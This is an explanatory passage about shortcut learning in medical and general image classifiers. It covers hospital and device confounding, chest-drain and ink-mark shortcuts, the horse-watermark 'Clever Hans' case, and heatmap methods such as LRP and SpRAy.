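The AUC is 0.736 plus half of 0.247, or 0.86, although the model gives every patient at the same hospital the same score. Suppose it also uses the appearance of the lungs well enough to reach an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital, while still ranking everyone at A above everyone at B. It then ranks 75 per cent of the previously tied pairs correctly, and the pooled AUC rises to 0.92.

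Using the hospital in this way is not even a mistake, as long as patients come from the same two places. Write $h$ for the hospital and $v$ for the appearance of the lungs, and assume that pneumonia looks the same at both. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{sick}\mid v,h)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid v,h)} = \frac{P(\text{sick}\mid h)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid h)} \times \frac{P(v\mid \text{sick})}{P(v\mid \text{healthy})}$$

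The first factor on the right is 300/700 at hospital A and 30/2,970 at hospital B, about 42 times lower. Learning this factor makes a network's predicted probabilities more accurate, which lowers the cross-entropy that training minimises. But the factor is the same for every patient at a hospital, so it does not help a doctor there decide who is ill. The network has not learned the correct value for a third hospital, and it may use A's or B's depending on which hospital's images the new one resembles.

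Counting pairs in the same way also explains the overall score of 0.931. At the pneumonia rates in the full datasets, about 73 per cent of the sick-healthy pairs in the mixed test combine a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98 per cent of cross-hospital pairs correctly. It ranked 73 per cent of pairs correctly within NIH and about 80 per cent within Mount Sinai.

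The pooled figure could mislead a hospital about how well the network would work on its own patients. Zech and colleagues set a cut-off for each test that would catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71 per cent of the patients without pneumonia on the mixture, but only 23 per cent in Indiana. It caught 38 of the 39 cases there, with about 76 false alarms for each case caught, partly because pneumonia was so rare among those patients.

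### Changing only the disease rates

NIH and Mount Sinai differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC (mixed) | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
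| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates are equal, the internal and external results agree. As the rates move apart, the internal score rises and the external score falls. This happens whichever rate is higher, so it is hard to attribute the effect to something peculiar to Mount Sinai's patients.

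Pooling the two hospitals certainly inflated the internal score, but it is harder to say whether it made the network worse for patients elsewhere. The measured fall in the external score is based on 39 cases of pneumonia, which give very imprecise estimates (the 95 per cent interval around 0.732 runs from 0.645 to 0.819). In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana.

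### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong cue was the small metal token that technicians place in the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, since its style differs between hospitals.

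Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. The cues probably include differences in exposure, processing and file compression that affect the whole image.

Training on images from one hospital would not be enough either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they went through the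 images by hand.

### When all the sick patients come from one source

Zech and colleagues pooled data from two hospitals that each had patients with and without pneumonia. By contrast, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, which was usually older. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near "worst-case confounding", because any systematic difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

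They rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. The source predicted the label for every image, so group DRO would have had no exceptions to give more weight. Methods that train a network to ignore an image's source also fail here, because a network that discards all information about the source also discards all information about the label.

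DenseNet-121 networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. This presumably means half of the AUC's margin above 0.5, since halving the AUC itself would make the networks no better than guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the fall in external performance. Simpler networks did no better on external data. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They then trained networks on the Spanish data instead. These images all came from one region, though the negatives came from one hospital and the positives came from several hospitals at a later date. The researchers had expected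 this combination to be less prone to shortcuts, but the networks again did well on internal test data and poorly on the other dataset.

### What the COVID-19 networks used

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on images for publication, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally examine for COVID-19.

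DeGrave and colleagues next used a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part redraws COVID-19-negative X-rays to look positive, and another is trained to distinguish the results from real positive X-rays. Training continues until the two are hard to tell apart. A further network learns to convert the images back, and a penalty for failing to recover the original discourages needless changes. The features the GAN alters may therefore be the ones that separate the two collections.

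The GAN changed the density of the lungs in the way a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. When the researchers ran their COVID-19 classifiers on the redrawn images, the predictions reliably changed. The GAN had therefore altered features that the classifiers relied on, although this test alone cannot separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

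The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test whether single features affected the networks' predictions. They first swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The marker from the positive image raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold, and the opposite swap lowered the positive image's odds by a factor of nearly 300. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four had a stronger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results show that the networks used the markers, but they come from a few chosen images, so they don't show how often a marker decided the diagnosis.

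These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one such model, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

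### Better-collected data

Other groups found similar failures in pooled COVID-19 data. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.38 on sources absent from training. This is worse than guessing, and can happen when a cue associated with COVID-19 in the training data is associated with its absence elsewhere. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined models trained on COVIDx, a popular pooled dataset, and found that none exceeded 45 per cent accuracy on an external test set. Almost all the children's X-rays in COVIDx were labelled as other kinds of pneumonia, so a network could distinguish these from COVID-19 partly by recognising a child's chest.

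Models trained on data with fewer such differences seem to perform more consistently on new data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one type of cue. If a detector can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, the cue is available there as a shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model trained on X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals. Its AUC was 0.82 on later patients there and 0.79 to 0.82 on three external datasets. These scores are much lower than the near-perfect ones common in early COVID-19 papers, perhaps because recognizing an image's source could not help the model.

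In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. This weakens the link between the hospital's signature and the label, much as equal pneumonia rates did for Zech and colleagues, though the signature remains in the images. More data may not help without this precaution. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), adding a large outside collection to the training set lowered internal performance on four of nine diseases. More detailed annotation, which shows the network where the disease is, improved external performance.

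### Knees and beer

Predicting a label that has nothing to do with the image is a useful test of how far confounding can go. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The dataset had more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. According to ZME Science, the networks scored 63 per cent for beans and 73 per cent for beer.

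No part of a knee determines what someone drinks, so there is no core feature, and any real success must come from features that correlate with the habit. The clinic could be one, as it is for pneumonia, if diets differ between clinic locations. The date could be another, and Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Age, sex and body weight may also affect both knees and diet, so the scores do not measure the influence of clinics and scanners alone.

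Many medical studies report similarly modest scores. Zech and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.75 at NIH for pneumonia, which does show on a chest X-ray. A researcher who reported a similar AUC for a plausible but unproven link, such as one between knee X-rays and later heart disease, would need to rule out shortcut learning.

### Traces of devices and cameras

Recent work has found signatures much fainter than a metal token. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied a newer kind of scanner that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They examined four machines of the same model, and each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy and faulty sensors.

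The researchers then corrected the faults they knew about in patient scans from two of the machines. A network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres across, about 1 per cent of the image, it reached 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

They also trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. When one machine had scanned more of the healthy patients in the training data and the other more of the sick ones, the networks performed well only on test data with a similar imbalance. When one machine had scanned all the healthy patients and the other all the sick ones, the networks' answers depended only on the machine. Networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well on both machines and on every test set, though the signatures were still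 in the images.

Ordinary photographs contain such traces too. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Photographers tend to use different settings for different subjects. In a large web collection, for example, images with captions about football were taken at longer focal lengths than images of plots of land. Each setting leaves slight marks in the pixels.

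To test whether encoders learn these marks because the marks predict an image's subject, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each category one combination and varied the share of its images that received it. As the share rose, the trained network's features carried more information about the JPEG settings, and also about the make of camera, which the researchers had not changed. When settings and category were strongly correlated, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed like the training set. The hospital studies showed the same pattern of good internal and poor external results, and here the spurious feature is practically invisible.

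Blurring images, changing their colours and converting them to greyscale during training greatly reduced the encoders' sensitivity to both compression and camera. This may not suit X-rays, where slight differences in brightness and texture can be signs of disease. The finding still matters for medicine because developers often start from a pretrained network, as Zech and DeGrave both did. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image models, warns that a shortcut in one pretrained model can carry over to many applications built on it.

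### Testing models with edited X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues edited markers by hand, one image at a time. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) automates a related test. The program takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as to add fluid around the lungs, and produces an edited version that keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings kept for the main study, the requested change was present in 89 to 99 per cent of cases.

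Here the spurious feature is another disease. Many models predict a dozen or more findings at once, and sick patients often have several, so a model can raise its estimate for one finding because it has detected another. The researchers took X-rays without any findings, added a single one, and recorded how the predictions for the others changed. The predictions changed in every model they tested. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may be correct. For most findings other than an enlarged heart, the radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the images edited to show that finding, so a model that reported an enlarged heart was not always wrong.

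Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on NIH X-rays together with edited copies. Its AUC for pneumonia at NIH was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for a similar model trained only on the real images. The gains were smaller on two outside collections, from 0.525 to 0.549 on CheXpert and from 0.664 to 0.675 on PadChest. The new model largely stopped treating one disease as evidence of another, but it tended to underestimate a disease when another was present because every edited image gained only one finding.

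### What a test at another hospital catches

Zech and DeGrave found their shortcuts because the spurious features no longer tracked the label at the new hospitals. Some researchers still rely on internal tests alone. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, penalise a network for using areas outside the lungs, and report that its F1-score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But their training and test images come from the same pooled COVID-19 collection. A network that uses only the lungs could still recognise an image's source from the contrast or sharpness there.

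Performance at the external hospital should also be reported separately. When Zech and colleagues added the Indiana images to the mixed test set, the network trained on images from the other two hospitals had an AUC of 0.934, slightly higher than without them. This combined score obscured the network's AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana images alone.

A change in score can have other causes. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports AUCs 5 to 11 per cent higher on external images than on internal ones, because human readers had agreed more often on the external labels. A large drop is also not inevitable. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a chest-scan model whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 and a prostate model whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

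A good score at new hospitals still does not prove that a network uses signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men have COVID-19 more often at both the original and new hospitals, a network that relies on sex will pass the external test. Covering parts of the image can expose some of these cases, since a network that still works when the lungs are covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but cautions that in eye photographs a network may look at the right region and still use the wrong feature within it.

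Shortcuts that come from medical practice are especially hard to catch because practice is similar across hospitals. Most hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, and most treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain that shows up on the next X-ray. A network that detects the scanner or the drain instead of the disease could therefore still pass a test on X-rays from another hospital.

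## Chest drains and ink marks left by earlier care

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors may treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Until the lung has fully expanded again, the patient's X-rays show both the collapse and the drain. A network trained on such images to detect pneumothorax can learn to detect the drain instead.

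### The patients without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

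Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A single label covers several distinct groups of patients, nobody has recorded which patient belongs to which group, and good average performance hides poor performance on one group. Measuring worst-group accuracy would expose the problem, but only after someone has labelled which images show a chest drain.

The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If both groups of patients are ranked against the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. That average would be 0.91, but the reported overall AUC is 0.87, and the researchers do not explain the difference. However, later studies found gaps in the same direction.

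The missed cases matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. Hospitals might also use such a network to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that radiologists at a Munich hospital took an average of 90 minutes to report an X-ray with a pneumothorax, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. A network that relied on drains would move already treated patients to the front of the queue and leave untreated ones waiting.

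Reading through errors is one of three ways that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest for finding hidden groups. It depends on someone noticing the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to notice. Another way is to list the groups in advance and label the test images accordingly. Doing this showed that a network that detected 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. But this method misses groups that nobody thought to list, and new treatments leave new traces on images.

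The remaining method automatically groups the positive test images into clusters with similar network features, then compares the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of those in the low-error cluster. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays. The network detected abnormalities more easily when the image showed metal hardware, but hardware was about equally common in both clusters.

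### The same cue at other hospitals

Chest drains, unlike hospital markers, also predict pneumothorax at other hospitals. In Rueckel and colleagues' Munich test set, drains appeared in 74.9 per cent of X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7 per cent of those without a pneumothorax. The figures are almost the same in SIIM-ACR, a public dataset drawn from the NIH collection, at 73.7 and 11.2 per cent according to the counts in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025).

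A rule that checked only for a drain would therefore have an AUC of about 0.81 in Munich. The established networks that Rueckel and colleagues tested there, which were trained on public data, reached 0.778 at most. Relying on drains would therefore have raised a network's score in an external test at this hospital.

Rueckel and colleagues had to split the Munich images by drain as well as by disease to expose the shortcut. One of their prototypes had an AUC of 0.767 for cases with a drain and 0.601 for cases without one. When the sick patients had no drain and the healthy ones did, the prototype could not tell them apart.

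In Munich, drains were about equally common in pneumothoraces of every size, and in SIIM-ACR they were slightly more common in the smallest. The data therefore do not support the objection that doctors might drain the larger pneumothoraces, which would be easier to see anyway.

Li and colleagues controlled for size by examining only the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. They tested eight foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images for others to adapt. One was Ark+, the model least affected by the edited X-rays in the RoentMod study. With a new last layer trained on SIIM-ACR, Ark+ had an AUC of 0.964 for pneumothorax overall. It detected 93.9 per cent of the small pneumothoraces with a drain and 48.3 per cent of those without. The other seven models had similar gaps. Only 138 small pneumothoraces had no drain, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the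 gaps are large.

The researchers also trained the models to outline the pneumothorax. The models did this badly whether or not there was a drain, even though they had classified the images with drains well. This suggests that they had recognised the drain rather than the collapsed lung.

Other audits show smaller effects. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes how confidence in a diagnosis builds up through the blocks of a medical image network. In the later blocks, a drain raised healthy patients' pneumothorax scores above those of healthy patients without one, but both groups still scored lower than patients with the disease.

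*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports detection rates for lung opacities with and without a visible medical device. Human readers working alone detected 78.4 per cent of opacities when a device was visible and 90.2 per cent when none was. The software, at its more sensitive setting, detected 100 per cent with a device and 96.7 per cent without. The software may have used the devices as a cue, though its 3.3-point difference is small enough that it could also be chance.

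### Drains that nobody recorded

Most datasets do not record drains, so such audits take a lot of work. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studied the drain shortcut on the CheXpert collection, but first had to train another network to find the drains. Its AUC was 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study discarded every X-ray for which the network's prediction was uncertain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medical datasets often lack the information needed to define groups for methods such as group DRO. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites the drain as a known shortcut, but its tests of detection methods on chest X-rays cover only sex, age and race.

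Rueckel and colleagues tried a remedy that does not require drain labels. Experts outlined the collapsed lung on every positive training image, and the network learned to locate the disease as well as detect it. This final prototype had an AUC of 0.892 for cases with a drain and 0.831 for cases without. The gap shrank from 0.17 in the earlier prototype to 0.06, even though the final one was trained on fewer images.

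The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The earlier prototype already had outlines for 47 per cent of its positive images, and the final one was also trained on X-rays from new clinics, including some from the Munich hospital itself. Still, using outlines has a clear advantage over methods that need group labels. It directs the network to the core feature, so it could also weaken shortcuts that nobody has discovered.

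### Ink beside a mole

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a network already on the European market as a medical device for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They photographed the same 130 lesions before and after marking the skin, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

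| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and specificity, the share of benign moles correctly classified as benign, fell from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent. Heatmaps linked the extra false alarms to the markings.

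Comparing the same lesions with and without added ink gives stronger evidence than comparing patients with and without drains, who may differ in other ways. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common on melanomas in its training images, but they did not check this.

The AUC fell much less than specificity, probably because ink raised most scores together. That would have left the order of the lesions largely intact but pushed many benign moles over the fixed cut-off. In a clinic where only some moles have ink, the ranking could be worse than in this test, because a marked benign mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

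Cropping raised specificity to 97.2 per cent, higher than on the original unmarked pictures, so the surrounding skin may have contained other misleading cues. Scale bars, which cameras or software add to show size, can also mislead the network. Physician's Weekly reported a later study by Winkler's team in which four types of scale bar reduced specificity to between 0 per cent, meaning the network flagged every benign mole, and 43.9 per cent.

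The main harm from ink marks is false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary surgery, while reliance on chest drains leads to missed disease in patients without a drain.

### When is a trace of treatment spurious?

A chest drain is evidence of pneumothorax, and the strength of that evidence depends on which patients the network sees. In Munich, drains were about 5.9 times as common in patients with pneumothorax as in those without it, so by Bayes' rule a drain alone multiplies the odds of the disease by about 5.9. Drains were absent from 25.1 per cent of X-rays with pneumothorax and 87.3 per cent of those without it, so the absence of a drain divides the odds by about 3.5.

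When a patient has just arrived in the emergency department, nobody has had time to insert a drain, even if the patient needs one, so the absence of a drain is not evidence either way. A network that learned the Munich factor would still mistakenly lower this patient's score.

One can reasonably argue that the drain is not spurious. Like a hospital's disease rate, the factor of 5.9 is correct as long as the network sees the same mix of patients as in training. The definition from work on algorithm selection requires a spurious feature to carry no additional information in deployment, so the drain would not qualify. The drain could also help someone search an archive for past cases. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) lists the words in clinical text that best predict a pneumothorax label, and "tube" and "pigtail" (a drain with a curled end)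 are both in the top ten.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues disagree, arguing that the drain is a result of treatment and has no causal role in the diagnosis. Detecting a pneumothorax from the drain also gives doctors no new information, because whoever inserted the drain already knew about the pneumothorax. Once a patient has a drain, doctors need to know whether any air remains, and they cannot tell that from the drain because every patient in this group has one. These arguments are convincing for a network meant to find undiagnosed disease, however stable the correlation is.

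In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) addressed the question by specifying when doctors should use the network. Clinicians described what they needed in ordinary language, and an AI coding agent built the network. The clinicians' knowledge of the drain problem helped reduce a measure of the network's reliance on drains from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from X-rays with drains fell from 40 to 19 per cent, close to the 16 per cent expected if drains had no influence.

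The instructions recommend the network for emergency patients and for checks after procedures that can puncture a lung, before anyone inserts a drain. They also warn that nobody has validated it for patients who already have one. It detects 68 per cent of pneumothoraces on X-rays without a drain, but only 55 per cent on X-rays with one. The lower detection rate is acceptable when the network is used to find new cases, but not when it is used to monitor treated patients.

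In other tasks, the tube is the core feature. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, tested commercial software that checks whether feeding tubes, breathing tubes and catheters are in the right place. Misplaced feeding tubes caused 21 deaths in England and Wales between 2005 and 2010. The software detected the devices with AUCs above 0.99 and judged their position with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91. But all ten misplaced breathing tubes that it missed were in patients who also had a device in the oesophagus. Tang and colleagues, several of whom worked for the software's maker, suspect another case of hidden stratification.

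Whether ink can act as a shortcut also depends on the patients. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguishes melanomas that have invaded deeper tissue from those that have not. The researchers kept images with ink because every lesion needed removal, so ink could not separate benign moles from melanomas. They concede that surgeons may have marked thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often, in which case ink could still be a shortcut.

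### Surgical tools that mark the safe zone

Drains and ink reflect a judgement that a doctor has already made, and so can the position of a tool in a surgical video. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied networks that highlight where it is safe or dangerous to cut during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Surgeons usually keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light there, so a network can locate the zone by locating the tool. Such a network would fail when the tool is in the wrong place, which is when the surgeon most needs guidance.

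The training and test images came from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries. This variety did not remove the shortcut, because surgeons use their tools in much the same way everywhere. Protserov and colleagues write that even a test set from a different institution does not reveal the bias, because the bias raises the model's score there too.

They instead looked for pairs of video frames that were nearly identical except for the position of a tool. A network that relied only on anatomy should highlight the same zones in both. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the original network averaged 0.87 across 23 short clips and scored 0.67 on the worst one. In some pairs, the predicted safe zone grew where a tool was present.

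To fix this, the researchers cut out pictures of tools from the training videos and pasted them into the training images at random positions and angles. With two tools pasted into each image, the average score rose to 0.91 and the worst clip's score to 0.77. Pasting black shapes with the same outlines barely helped, so the benefit did not come merely from hiding parts of the picture. Retraining the last layer did not help.

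They treated lighting similarly, by brightening random spots in the training images. Before this, shining a simulated light on the predicted safe zone caused 5 per cent of the pixels marked dangerous to change to safe, compared with 1.5 per cent afterwards.

As the researchers had expected, accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly changed, because tools and lighting mark the safe zone in those images too. The researchers expect the original shortcut to do the most harm to trainees and to surgeons in hospitals with few resources, who may handle tools and lighting differently from the experts in the videos. They have not yet tested either network on operations by less experienced surgeons.

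## The source tag on horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a copyright watermark at the bottom or bottom left. The tagged pictures came from one horse-themed website. Unlike a chest drain, the tag doesn't reflect anyone's judgement about what is in the picture.

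Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier on this dataset. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the picture statistically and takes a weighted sum. They were scored on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right pictures above the rest. Across all categories, the deep network scored 72.1 per cent and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0 per cent, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

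Heatmaps suggested that the two classifiers relied on different parts of the horse pictures. Those for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier often highlighted the bottom left corner, where the source tag appeared. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, but the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

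These edits involved a few chosen pictures, but results across the test set were consistent with them. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, and the deep network did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier describes each region of the picture separately, so it can easily pick out a cue that always appears in the same corner. The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

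### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike a saliency map, LRP divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts with the score for "horse" and works backwards through the layers. Each unit has some relevance, $R_j$, and shares it among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

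Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, usually the activation of $i$ multiplied by the weight between them. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1. It passes a relevance of 4 back to the first contributor and 2 to the second. A unit that contributed to several others sums the relevance they pass back. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

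Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes the denominator tiny and the shares very large. Analysts therefore use variants of the rule that add a small constant or handle the two signs separately. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spread relevance evenly over each patch, so its heatmaps are coarser than the deep network's. A heatmap therefore depends on both the classifier and the analyst's choice of rule.

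### Sorting the heatmaps

Looking at every heatmap is impractical for thousands of pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups for a person to inspect.

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same coarse grid, 20 by 20 cells in this study.
3. Link each heatmap to its $k$ most similar neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of pictures. Set $W_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked, and 0 otherwise.
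4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump.
5. Assign each heatmap to a group and inspect examples from each.

(The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, so that they could compare categories of different sizes.)

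The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the wooden hurdles at show-jumping events. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because its place on the grid depends on the picture's shape. If so, SpRAy could have trouble with a cue whose position varies between pictures. Neither the pictures nor the deep network's heatmaps separated in this way.

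The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps. SpRAy's new finding was that the deep network used image padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels along their borders. In aeroplane pictures, which often show clear sky, this produced plain blue bands. Inspecting heatmaps from all 20 categories by hand had not revealed that the network used these bands. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

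The padding is the better evidence that heatmaps can expose a shortcut nobody suspects, though a person still had to look at the group and realise that the blue bands were not part of the photograph.

### When the user does not know what to look for

Success stories like these come from researchers who found a shortcut, so they don't show how often a heatmap fails to reveal one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks to use shortcuts chosen in advance.

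The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In the training data for each shortcut network, the researchers gave one category a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They then added the same feature to test images that the network had placed in other categories. If more than 85 per cent of these images moved to the marked category, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. A normal network had to stay below 10 per cent for every feature and category.

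The study covered three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four methods, TCAV, and influence functions. TCAV takes example images of a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag, and measures how strongly a category's score depends on that concept. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a given prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that had it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For bone age, the scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers explicitly tested for them. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the background blur, and TCAV detected it poorly even when the researchers tested for it.

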